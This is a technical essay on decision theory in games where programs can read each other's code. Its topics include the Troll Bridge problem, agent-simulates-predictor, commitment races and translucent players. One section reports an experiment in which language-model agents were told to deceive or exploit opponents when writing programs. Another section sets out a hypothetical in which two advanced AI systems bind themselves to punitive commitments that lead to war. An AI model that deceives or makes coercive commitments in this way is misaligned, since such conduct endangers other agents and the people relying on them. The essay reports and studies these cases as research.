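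The same edit, with D inserted instead of C, would show how the opponent responds to defection. The grounded FairBot would then cooperate only with probability ε, while CooperateBot, which contains no call to the agent, would still cooperate. No rank-0 modal agent can draw this distinction and still cooperate with FairBot. The edit requires no impossible supposition, because the edited opponent is a different program, in which a fixed answer replaces the result of running the agent. This resembles Pearl's surgery on a causal graph, applied to the opponent's code. It shares FDT's main difficulty, since someone has to find every place where the opponent's move depends on the agent's.

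The post's test fails on this point when the tester plays its own copy. The copy never runs its opponent, so there is no call to replace. The tester can't establish that the copy will cooperate, and both defect. To fix this, the edit would have to account for the fact that the copy's move depends on its opponent because the copy inspects a modified version of that opponent. But if the edit inserted C for every inspection of a modified program, an exploiter could rewrite the tester's code to "return D", inspect the result and again look harmless.

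The tester also fails against opponents that are nice but slow. BudgetBot runs its opponent for one second, copies its move if the run finishes, and otherwise defects. The tester correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. But if BudgetBot can't finish running the tester in a second, it defects, and the tester gets 0. According to the post, BudgetBot can time out against the grounded FairBot too. One commenter suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, some of which it could pass on to the programs it runs. Every simulation would then end, but the programs would still need a default move for when they ran out of steps.

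### Language models that read and write programs

In tournaments of this kind, many entries have relied on superficial features of the programs' text. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, around 2014, in which programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained such words but defected. Filan took part in a later tournament that limited programs' length and running time, where many programs looked for a string that by itself meant "I will cooperate with you".

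Language models can read more of the code than that. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against a program that always cooperates. The researchers then hid the strategies' names and, in a harder version, scrambled every name in the code.

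| Model | Original names | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted to reason step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), answering directly | 56.4% | 58.1% | 43.6% |

The better models evidently followed the logic of the code and did not just recognize names like "tit for tat". They did worse on strategies that use randomness, as the grounded FairBot does. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the limits of newer ones. A larger limitation is that the question covers only how a strategy treats a cooperator, and CooperateBot and a reciprocator both cooperate with one. A model could answer every item correctly without considering what the strategy does to a defector.

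In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each match lasted 10 "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs played 10 rounds of a game while able to read each other's code. From the second meta-round on, an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where that helped. They ran each pairing 10 times, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid.

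The programs used their opponent's code most in the first meta-round, and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other. A second model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the later programs did not react to the opponent's previous program. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents mostly stopped analyzing code and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves. In a simulated evolution based on average payoffs, populations of purely cooperative agents and of purely deceptive agents were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game.

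One program in the coin game simulated the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and chose the move that led to the best score. However, it predicted the replies with a general rule for a greedy player. Since the reply came after the move, this was ordinary causal reasoning. Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma has a similar effect. An agent that defects in one round can see how its opponent responds in the next, so it has little need to work out the response from the code.

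Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, have a language model read an opponent's code and write the best response to it. The model repeatedly revises its program based on the payoffs from test games and whether the code runs. The opponent's program stays fixed throughout, so the method amounts to program substitution, in which the model tries different programs against the same opponent and keeps what works. They tested it on coordination games and a grid-based foraging task, where the players' main problem is acting together rather than resisting a temptation to defect.

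In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, participants describe their strategies in a few paragraphs of prose instead of code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulates one-shot games in which one strategy divides a fixed sum between itself and another. The recipient makes no move, so it can't respond to a selfish division within the same game.

None of these experiments isolates reasoning about one's own defection. A one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma could, if a model had to write one program to play both CooperateBot and the grounded FairBot, with no trial games. Both opponents cooperate with a cooperator, so to defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with FairBot, the model would have to work out from their code what each does when its opponent defects.

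## An agent that can work out its predictor's answer

The grounded FairBot runs its opponent and copies the resulting move. An agent that only maximizes its own payoff would instead defect whatever move it found, since defecting always yields 1 more. An opponent that predicts this has no reason to cooperate with it.

Gary Drescher posed a version of Newcomb's problem that isolates this difficulty, which researchers call "agent simulates predictor". As before, box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only box B. But this predictor has much less computing power than the agent. It can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much it can compute. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. The reasoning then goes as follows:

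1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether box B is full.
2. The answer has probability 1 whichever action the agent supposes it will take, so the agent treats the contents of box B as settled.
3. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one whether box B is full or empty, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't run the simulation in step 1, but it knows that the agent will run it and then take both boxes. It leaves box B empty.

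The agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that the predictor could see would take one box would get $1,000,000.

UDT in its usual form doesn't avoid this trap. It chooses a policy without updating on what it observes, but it accepts whatever the agent can deduce, and the agent has deduced from the predictor's code that the box is empty. Demski and Garrabrant list "logical updatelessness", which would extend UDT's approach to deduced facts, among the open problems of decision theory.

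### Longer searches and stronger axioms

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the story, following a model by Slepnev in which each player has a different advantage. One player can search every proof in PA. The other can search only proofs up to some length N, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent uses proof-based UDT, which looks for the best payoff first.

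Suppose the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the unlimited search. The agent's search ends, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing the computation. ZFC proves that PA proves only true statements, so the agent can prove that the predictor fills box B exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box.

If the two players swap resources, the agent takes both boxes. The predictor's search now ends, and PA can prove what is in box B by tracing that search. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both pays $1,001,000. If it is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000, and the agent finds no proof of anything better. The predictor can establish all this with a short proof in ZFC, so it leaves the box empty.

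The argument carries over to the Prisoner's Dilemma if the opponent cooperates exactly when it proves that the agent cooperates.

| Agent's search | Opponent's search | Opponent's move if the agent cooperates, as the agent proves it | Opponent's move if the agent defects, as the agent proves it | Agent's move and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to length N | PA, unlimited | C | D | C, 2 |
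| PA, unlimited | ZFC, up to length N | D | D | D, 1 |

In the second row, the agent has proved that its opponent defects. Both "if I defect, my opponent defects" and "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" follow from that, so neither describes how the opponent would respond to the agent's move. Proof search therefore recommends defection, as causal decision theory does, and the agent gets 1 where a less thorough agent could have got 2.

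The agent may not be making a mistake. One commenter on the post noted that PA can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent, and that an agent may be right to two-box if it can't rule out that the predictor reasons from a contradiction. The same commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves "if I take one box, I get $0" and doesn't also prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". Proving both would give the agent a sign that something was wrong, but when it proves only the first, the misleading conditional looks like an ordinary fact about the boxes.

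### Choosing a policy before looking

The agent can keep its superior knowledge and still do well if it commits beforehand to a response for each opponent move it might discover. It has four such policies, and the table gives its payoff for each one against the limited prover from the second row above and against two simpler opponents.

| Policy | Limited prover | DefectBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
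| Cooperate regardless | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Defect regardless | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Copy the opponent's move | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Copying works against the limited prover for the same reason that FairBot and the grounded FairBot cooperate, provided N is large enough for the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Doing the opposite fails because the prover can't find a valid proof that the agent cooperates. If it found one, it would cooperate and the agent would defect, which would contradict the proof. So the prover defects, and the agent cooperates and gets 0.

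The agent must settle on copying before it learns the opponent's move, because afterwards defecting always looks better.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) considers how an agent with limited computing power might make that early choice. It could use logical induction, which works like a market where traders bet on mathematical statements and prices improve the longer the market runs. The agent uses prices from early in the market's run to choose a policy, then follows that policy whatever it works out later. In Drescher's problem, the early prices might not yet indicate what is in box B, but might already reflect that the predictor is usually right. The agent would then choose to take one box.

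This depends on choosing at the right moment. Very early prices are chaotic, and a policy based on them could be absurd. If the agent waits too long, the prices already reflect the prediction, and the agent takes both boxes. Demski asks whether there is a principled way to avoid both errors. The agent would need to know which facts to ignore when it chooses a policy, which is close to the original question of which facts depend on its choice.

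### Declining to look

A cruder remedy is for the agent not to simulate the predictor. It can then reason as it would in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where the prediction is reliable but unknown to the agent, and take one box.

But this restraint helps only if the predictor knows about it. The predictor bases its prediction on what the agent is able to compute, so an agent that could look but privately decides not to may still find an empty box. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that making yourself less intelligent to gain this kind of advantage runs into the same problems as any other precommitment. Restraint is also a disadvantage when the opponent might be DefectBot, because an agent that refuses to examine its opponent can't copy its move and has to cooperate with everyone or with no one.

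A participant in a later discussion of Demski's work suggested a compromise in which the agent calculates its opponent's behavior but refuses to look at certain aspects of it. The agent would then have to know which aspects are dangerous before it has seen them.

### Reasoning as a kind of time

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) describes a chess player who imagines moving her bishop, sees that she would lose and decides against it. Demski calls her "logically later" than the imagined game because her actual move depends on it. An agent that simulates its predictor makes itself logically later than the prediction, which is why it sees the prediction as something it can't influence. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be logically later, which can be unwise.

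Slepnev's model shows why it can be unclear which player comes first. If logical time is the time at which a theorem prover reaches a result, a player can be later by searching longer or by using stronger axioms. The agent with PA searches longer and its predictor uses stronger axioms, so each is later in one sense. The agent can't recognize the predictor's advantage, so it concludes that the predictor comes first. Demski thinks logical induction can merge the two senses, because an inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. An early predictor can then forecast a later agent well, but never with complete certainty.

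On this view, a one-shot game has a history made up of similar games that are small enough for an agent to work out, including the same game between the same players when both have had less time to think. An agent can therefore play tit for tat in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma by copying what its opponent did in the version with less thinking time. If both players do this and cooperate in the shortest version, they cooperate in every version and each get 2. An agent that defects in every version gets 1 as soon as its opponent has earlier versions to look at.

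The same idea bears on whether Drescher's problem is a fair test of a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not how. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong doubts that this defence covers a predictor that can foresee only sufficiently simple algorithms. One reply involves a long series of such problems in which the later players have enough computing power to simulate all the earlier ones. A predictor using logical induction would learn from the agent's record, whatever the agent's code looked like, so only the agent's policy would matter. Leong's own answer to the original problem is that interacting with other agents is sometimes unfair.

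Appealing to a history assumes that the agent cares about, or at least chooses for, every version of the game, but it receives a payoff in only one. If its opponent has looked only at shorter versions, defecting in this version earns 3. Demski notes that agents based on logical induction do worse even on their current decision when they consider only that decision's payoff. An agent has to evaluate a whole policy to see the value of cooperating, so logical time doesn't replace policy selection. Logical time also doesn't determine which policy to choose, because the folk theorem for repeated games allows almost any outcome, including nearly constant defection. As one commenter pointed out, two agents may also have no incentive to imagine the same series of games.

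Demski calls logical time an informal aid to intuition and warns against taking it too seriously. He says it adds nothing formal to an account of logical counterfactuals.

Some later writers speak of "strategic time", in which one decision comes after another if the agent making it can base it on the other. Suppose a coin toss determines whether two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code, or divide a sum of money with the code visible. In the second case, each program can work out how the other would have played the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one program would have defected against a cooperator, gaining 1 and making the cooperator lose 2, the cooperator can insist on 2 more when they divide the money. Defecting then lowers a program's average payoff by half a point. The division game can therefore enforce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though only one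 of the two games is ever played. This assumes that the sum is large enough for the demand to hurt, and that the wronged program is willing to walk away if its opponent refuses.

### Racing to commit

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game that shows the advantage of going first. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the total is 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human plays against a UDT agent that can simulate her. She reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the best it can do.

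*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces this to a game in which each player writes 1 or 2 and the total may not exceed 3. If a player's opponent foresees her choice with probability p and responds to it, writing 2 earns her 2p on average, while writing 1 always earns her 1, so she should write 2 whenever p is greater than one half. Commenters correctly objected that this game is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, than to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Committing to drive straight works in Chicken because an opponent who foresees it does best to swerve, but a bare commitment to defect gains nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an opponent who foresees it does best to defect too.

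A conditional commitment can still exploit an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a program commits to cooperate 60% of the time with an opponent that is certain to cooperate, and to defect against all others. An opponent that reads this commitment and cooperates gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, more than the 1 it would get by defecting. The committed program gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. But if both programs make this commitment, neither is certain to cooperate, so both defect and get 1 each.

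Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this danger is general. Agents that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, will threaten anyone who might give in and will themselves give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments, regardless of which commits first in clock time. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it early, before they have thought much about what they are committing to. This incentive to commit hastily is a serious objection to choosing a policy before looking.

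Even well-meant commitments can lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into war.

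An obvious reply is that intelligent agents would see the disaster coming and commit to something better. Kokotajlo answers that they would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing first, and the latter would make them commit sooner than they otherwise should. Another reply is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that software can bind itself to a commitment by changing its own code, and that it can more easily be credible when others can inspect its reasoning. He doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is big.

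In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating to disaster. Delaying simulation doesn't help two programs that both make the 60% demand, since they clash because neither took account of the other.

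A more promising reply is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. If a program gives in to the 60% demand with probability 0.7, decided by a random draw before the match, the program making the demand averages 0.7 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.98, slightly less than the 2 it would get by offering equal terms. The responder averages 1.14, only 0.06 less than if it always gave in, and two programs that define fairness differently still reach a deal most of the time. But this policy deters only an opponent that considers the response before it commits, and the responder has to adopt the policy before it learns of the demand.

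Agents could also agree to a waiting period before commitments become binding, so that each can revise its own after seeing the other's. This would prevent some accidental clashes, but agents could then race to influence the decisions at the end of the period. They would also have to accept the rule before making any commitments that conflict with it.

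## The Troll Bridge problem: an opponent that punishes faulty reasoning

The opponents considered so far respond to the agent's move or to the policy behind it. An opponent could also respond to the agent's reasons, punishing a move only if it came from faulty logic. Demski described such a case in the 2019 forum post *Troll Bridge* and credited the results to Sam Eisenstat.

An agent has to cross a river. It gets 0 if it wades across, and 10 if it takes a bridge and the bridge holds. A troll under the bridge can prove facts about the agent and blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", in which case the agent gets −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it and PA, the logic the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, a program that always took the bridge would get 10.

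### A proof that the bridge will blow up

Demski's agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. For this problem, we can simplify its rule: it crosses if PA proves "if I cross, I get 10", and otherwise it wades. Write K for "the agent crosses". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. K → □(K → payoff 10), from the agent's code.
2. □(K → payoff 10) → □K, because PA can check such a proof and read in the code that the agent then crosses.
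3. If □(K → payoff −10) and K, then □¬K, because line 1 gives a proof of a different payoff for crossing.
4. If □(K → payoff −10) and K, then □⊥, from lines 1 to 3.
5. If □(K → payoff −10) and K, then the payoff is −10, from line 4 and the troll's rule.
6. □(K → payoff −10) → (K → payoff −10), which restates line 5.
7. K → payoff −10, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

The agent can also prove that wading pays 0, so it wades. (Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming K. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general, and the order above avoids the problem.)

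Demski objects that the agent is certain of disaster when it ought to be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to the wading, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

### The conjecture about short proofs

Eisenstat had found this structure earlier, without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In his example, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Writing A for "the agent takes action 1", we can derive "if I take action 1, I get 0" in PA as follows:

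1. A → □(A → payoff 10), from the agent's code.
2. □(A → payoff 10) → □A, by the same reasoning as for the bridge.
3. A → □(payoff 10), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(payoff 10) → □¬□⊥, because the environment pays 10 only if PA is consistent.
5. □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as PA itself can prove it.
6. A → □⊥, from lines 3 to 5.
7. A → payoff 0, from line 6 and the environment's code.

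The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, although PA is consistent and one would expect action 1 to pay 10.

In the conjecture that Eisenstat's title refers to, Scott Garrabrant tried to use proof length to tell genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of A → B is much shorter than the shortest proof of A → ¬B, then B would happen if A were true. The five-and-ten problem shows why this idea is appealing. A straightforward proof that taking the 10 yields 10 needs only the environment's code, while a proof that it yields 0 must also go through the agent's reasoning. Garrabrant left "much shorter" and "would happen" undefined. He claimed only that a much shorter proof is enough to make a counterfactual genuine, not that every genuine counterfactual has a shorter proof.

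Slepnev's malicious source of proofs had already cast doubt on the conjecture, since a long computation in the environment can make the proof of the correct payoff longer than the proof of a wrong one. Eisenstat's example needs no such computation. "If I take action 1, I get 0" has a proof, but "if I take action 1, I don't get 0" has none, because the agent takes action 1 and gets 0 at world 0. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong payoff however one defines "much shorter".

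Eisenstat also considers an agent that searches only proofs of up to n characters, since one might object to comparing a proof with no proof at all. The argument that action 1 yields a payoff of 0 still works, and its length grows only like log n. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10, by simulating the agent in full and showing that it takes action 2. But any such proof must be longer than n characters, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1.

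*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by adding "PA is consistent" to the premises. With that premise and action 1, a payoff of 10 follows directly from the environment's code, while deriving a payoff of 0 requires a longer argument through Gödel's theorem. The proposal covered only an observer's counterfactuals about an agent, not the agent's own, and an update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* nevertheless developed the idea into a variant of logical induction that gives definite answers about impossible worlds.

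### Why the chicken rule does not help

The chicken rule excludes vacuous conditionals, such as "if I take the 10, I get 0" in the five-and-ten problem. But "if I cross, I get −10" is not vacuous, because the agent crosses at world 0, where PA proves everything and the troll blows up the bridge.

The order in which an agent considers its actions can change the result. Suppose proof-based UDT considers wading before crossing. At world 0 it finds a proof that wading yields 10, so it wades. Therefore, if this agent crosses, PA must be consistent and the bridge must be safe. PA can prove this implication, so the agent crosses and gets 10.

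A commenter had made a similar objection, that Demski's argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answered that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that one can change the troll to match the agent. For proof-based UDT, a troll that checks whether PA+1 is inconsistent is enough.

| Agent and troll | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
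| Crosses only on a proof of 10; troll checks PA | crosses, −10 | wades, 0 | wades, 0 |
| Proof-based UDT, considering wading first; troll checks PA | wades, 0 | crosses, 10 | crosses, 10 |
| Proof-based UDT, considering wading first; troll checks PA+1 | wades, 0 | crosses, −10 | wades, 0 |

In the last row, the agent crosses at world 1 because PA there proves that it wades, which makes "if I cross, I get 10" vacuously provable. Crossing because of such a proof is the implicit form of playing chicken, and the troll now punishes it. Giving the agent stronger axioms doesn't always solve the problem. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 crosses safely if the troll checks PA, but wades if the troll checks PA+1.

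Demski calls this a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule is open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. But the rule sometimes makes the agent act for a reason that a troll can punish, and Löb's theorem turns that possibility into a certainty. Dropping the rule offers little escape, because Benson-Tilsen showed that no other design is safe, at least for his class of simple agents.

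### Agents that weigh the risk

An agent that can act on probabilities seems better able to cross. If it believes the bridge will blow up with probability p, the expected value of crossing is 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, which is positive whenever p is below one half. Sauer, commenting on Demski's post, argued that an agent confident in its own consistency would cross for this reason, and that doing so would not show that it was inconsistent.

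Demski replies with an agent that follows EDT and is certain of everything PA proves. The agent also follows the probabilistic form of the chicken rule, so if it assigns probability zero to either crossing or wading, it takes that action. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule.

Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. It would cross anyway only if it had assigned probability zero to crossing, in which case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it outright.

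The agent wades no matter how confident it was in its logic beforehand. It also wades if the penalty for the explosion is only 0.000001 instead of 10, because it no longer treats the explosion as a risk to weigh against the possible gain. This objection is stronger than the one from the purely logical version, where the agent could not act on a favourable gamble.

Occasional random crossings don't help if the troll also counts them as a dumb reason. Demski says that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. He omits the derivation for this case, so the result is less certain than the one for EDT. The argument is also harder to make for an agent with limited computing power, which may cross before it has found the proof. Demski expects the bounded version of Löb's theorem to cover such agents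 under suitable assumptions.

Whether a reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning fails depends on its initial beliefs. If the troll punishes only exploratory crossings, a learner that starts out expecting the bridge to be safe crosses every time and keeps getting 10. One that starts out pessimistic crosses only to explore, and the troll punishes it. The EDT agent, by contrast, fails whatever probability it first gave to PA's being inconsistent.

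### Is the inference a mistake?

The agent first supposes that it crosses, or takes action 1, and infers that its proof search must have succeeded. Eisenstat objects that this step is "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. Pearl's method of cutting the causal arrows into an action avoids such steps, but Eisenstat thinks logic has no good counterpart yet.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. A lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT is usually taken to advise against smoking, since smoking is evidence of the lesion. Similarly, crossing is evidence that PA is inconsistent, but it doesn't make PA inconsistent.

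Demski also finds the reasoning circular. A chess player might see that she can put her queen in danger and force checkmate in four moves, but then reason that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she shouldn't try. A commenter answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day might sensibly reason this way, and Demski conceded the point. He still rejects the reasoning if the move looks poor only because she expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks poor.

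The same commenter also defended the inference more plainly, roughly as follows. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved my own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge blows up. Demski accepts this as a fair summary of the proof-based agent's reasoning and agrees that it isn't obviously pathological.

The conditional isn't false either. Anyone who knew the simplified agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent. One defender argued that the agent is therefore right about what kind of agent it is, and that a designer who dislikes the result should give it a different logic. An agent that refused to act until it was certain of its logic would do nothing, but he wouldn't call that an error, since that certainty isn't available. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory go further and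 believe that the agent really controls whether PA is consistent. Demski's verdict on proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable.

One commenter largely reconciles the two sides by arguing that the conditional is right for an observer who sees the agent cross but wrong for an agent deciding whether to cross. The defence is also much weaker for the EDT agent, which needs no proof of safety to cross, so its crossing need not show that anything is wrong with it. Crossing shows a fault only once the agent lets the proof settle its choice.

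### Separating counterfactuals from conditionals

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski himself proposes that an agent should not calculate its counterfactuals from its conditional beliefs. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) draws the same lesson from Troll Bridge. Under Demski's proposal, the agent would hold a separate expectation for each action, for example 10 for crossing and 0 for wading, and use these to choose.

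This blocks the proof. Suppose again that PA proves that crossing pays −10. The agent's separate expectation for crossing can still be 10, so it may cross because crossing looks good, and then the troll does not blow up the bridge. The step from "PA proves that crossing is disastrous" to "crossing is disastrous" therefore fails, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied. Without a proof that crossing is disastrous, the agent's conditional belief about crossing can also be 10.

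Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. He therefore wants the two to agree in situations that actually arise but be free to differ under a supposition. He admits that he hasn't worked out a full theory that does this.

A commenter objected that such an agent must be willing to trust an expectation it has proved wrong. Demski accepts this, and thinks any solution will require something similar. He thinks the agent should learn what happens when it crosses by crossing similar bridges. The commenter preferred an agent that stops thinking before it finds the damaging proof. But the proof is short, and Demski replied that an agent that stops early enough to miss it may not yet have sensible beliefs about anything else. Another option is an agent that reasons logically but a little loosely,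 so it can keep disbelieving something it has seen proved. Demski finds this unprincipled, because tightening the agent's beliefs would make its decisions worse.

### A troll in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The same argument can lead an agent to conclude wrongly that its opponent would defect if the agent defected. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's code, defects if the agent defects and PA is inconsistent, and otherwise cooperates. The agent gets 3 for defecting if PA is consistent, 1 for defecting if it isn't, and 2 for cooperating, so the game has the same structure as Eisenstat's example. An agent that defects only if PA proves that defecting yields 3 will prove "if I defect, my opponent defects" and cooperate. (TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot, is unrelated to this problem.)

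A second opponent copies the agent's move but defects if PA is inconsistent. Against this opponent, an agent that cooperates only if PA proves that cooperating yields a payoff of 2 will prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and then defect. The table lists the agent's move first.

| Opponent | World 0 | World 1 and above | Agent's payoff | Payoff to a program that always makes the other move |
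|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes only defection, and only if PA is inconsistent | D, D | C, C | 2 | 3, for DefectBot |
| Copies the agent, but defects if PA is inconsistent | C, D | D, D | 1 | 2, for CooperateBot |

If the inference is a mistake, the agent has misjudged both opponents, since the first is harmless to a defector and the second would have reciprocated. A proved conditional about the opponent's response is then unreliable even if the agent makes the move at some world on the chain, which was the sign of an informative conditional in the five-and-ten problem. If the inference is correct, the response to a defection includes whatever the defection would reveal about the agent's own logic. The agent is then right to avoid a move it can't prove safe, and DefectBot's payoff of 3 is irrelevant because DefectBot's defection reveals nothing.

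Someone who rejects the inference still needs a reason to accept the similar one about an exact copy, where the agent also reasons from its own defection to its opponent's. FDT's logical graph has an arrow from the output of the agent's algorithm to the copy's move but none from that output to the consistency of PA, so the troll's bridge stands and the first opponent above still cooperates. But these answers depend on someone having already decided where the arrows go.

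## Players who think their change of plan may be noticed

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) call players opaque if a change in one player's strategy does not affect the others'. They study translucent players, who believe that others may notice a change of strategy and respond to it.

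In their example, two large firms must each decide whether to cooperate or sue the other. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a large penalty. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but the decision may leak. Suppose a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing too. The firm then does better to cooperate if the probability of a leak times the penalty exceeds the reward. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, adding 2 to every payoff gives the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

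### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a player plans to cooperate and expects her opponent to cooperate too. She believes that if she switched to defecting, her opponent would notice with probability d and defect as well. Cooperating yields 2. Defecting yields 3(1 − d) + d = 3 − 2d, so cooperating is at least as good when d is at least one half. Defecting yields 3 if d is 0, which is the standard answer, and 1 if d is 1, which is the payoff FDT assigns to defecting against an exact copy.

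*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) also lets the player doubt that her opponent plans to cooperate. If he plans to cooperate with probability p, her expected payoff from cooperating is 2p. If she defects, he cooperates only if he planned to and doesn't notice, which has probability p(1 − d), so her expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when pd is at least one half.

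| Probability p that the opponent plans to cooperate | Payoff for cooperating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | no value is high enough |

The last row shows how this model differs from playing against an exact copy. In the model, detecting a change of plan can make a cooperator defect, but a defector never switches to cooperating. A player who expects her opponent to defect should therefore defect too, even if he would certainly notice a change of plan. An exact copy would match her move whether she cooperated or defected, so the case d = 1 agrees with the exact-copy case only if she already expects cooperation.

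With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever defecting would lower the probability that the opponent cooperates by more than one half. This rule also applies to the opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time, for which the drop is 0.6 under FDT (from 0.8 to 0.2) and zero under CDT.

### Counterfactual beliefs

Halpern and Pass describe the players' beliefs with a set of states, each of which specifies every player's strategy and beliefs. A "closest-state function" takes a state, a player and a strategy, and gives the state that would result if that player switched to that strategy. One switch may set off a chain of reactions, and the function gives the state in which the chain settles. The only requirements are that the player uses the new strategy in the resulting state and that "switching" to her current strategy changes nothing.

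A player's counterfactual beliefs follow from this function. She replaces each state she considers possible with the state her switch would lead to, and carries the probability over. In the example above, she considers two states possible, and both players cooperate in each. Her opponent is alert in the first, which has probability d, and inattentive in the second. If she switches to defecting, the first state leads to mutual defection and the second to a state where only she defects.

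A player is rational if the expected payoff of her current strategy, under her current beliefs, is at least as high as that of any alternative under her counterfactual beliefs about that alternative. This is the usual definition of rationality if the closest-state function never changes the other players' strategies or beliefs.

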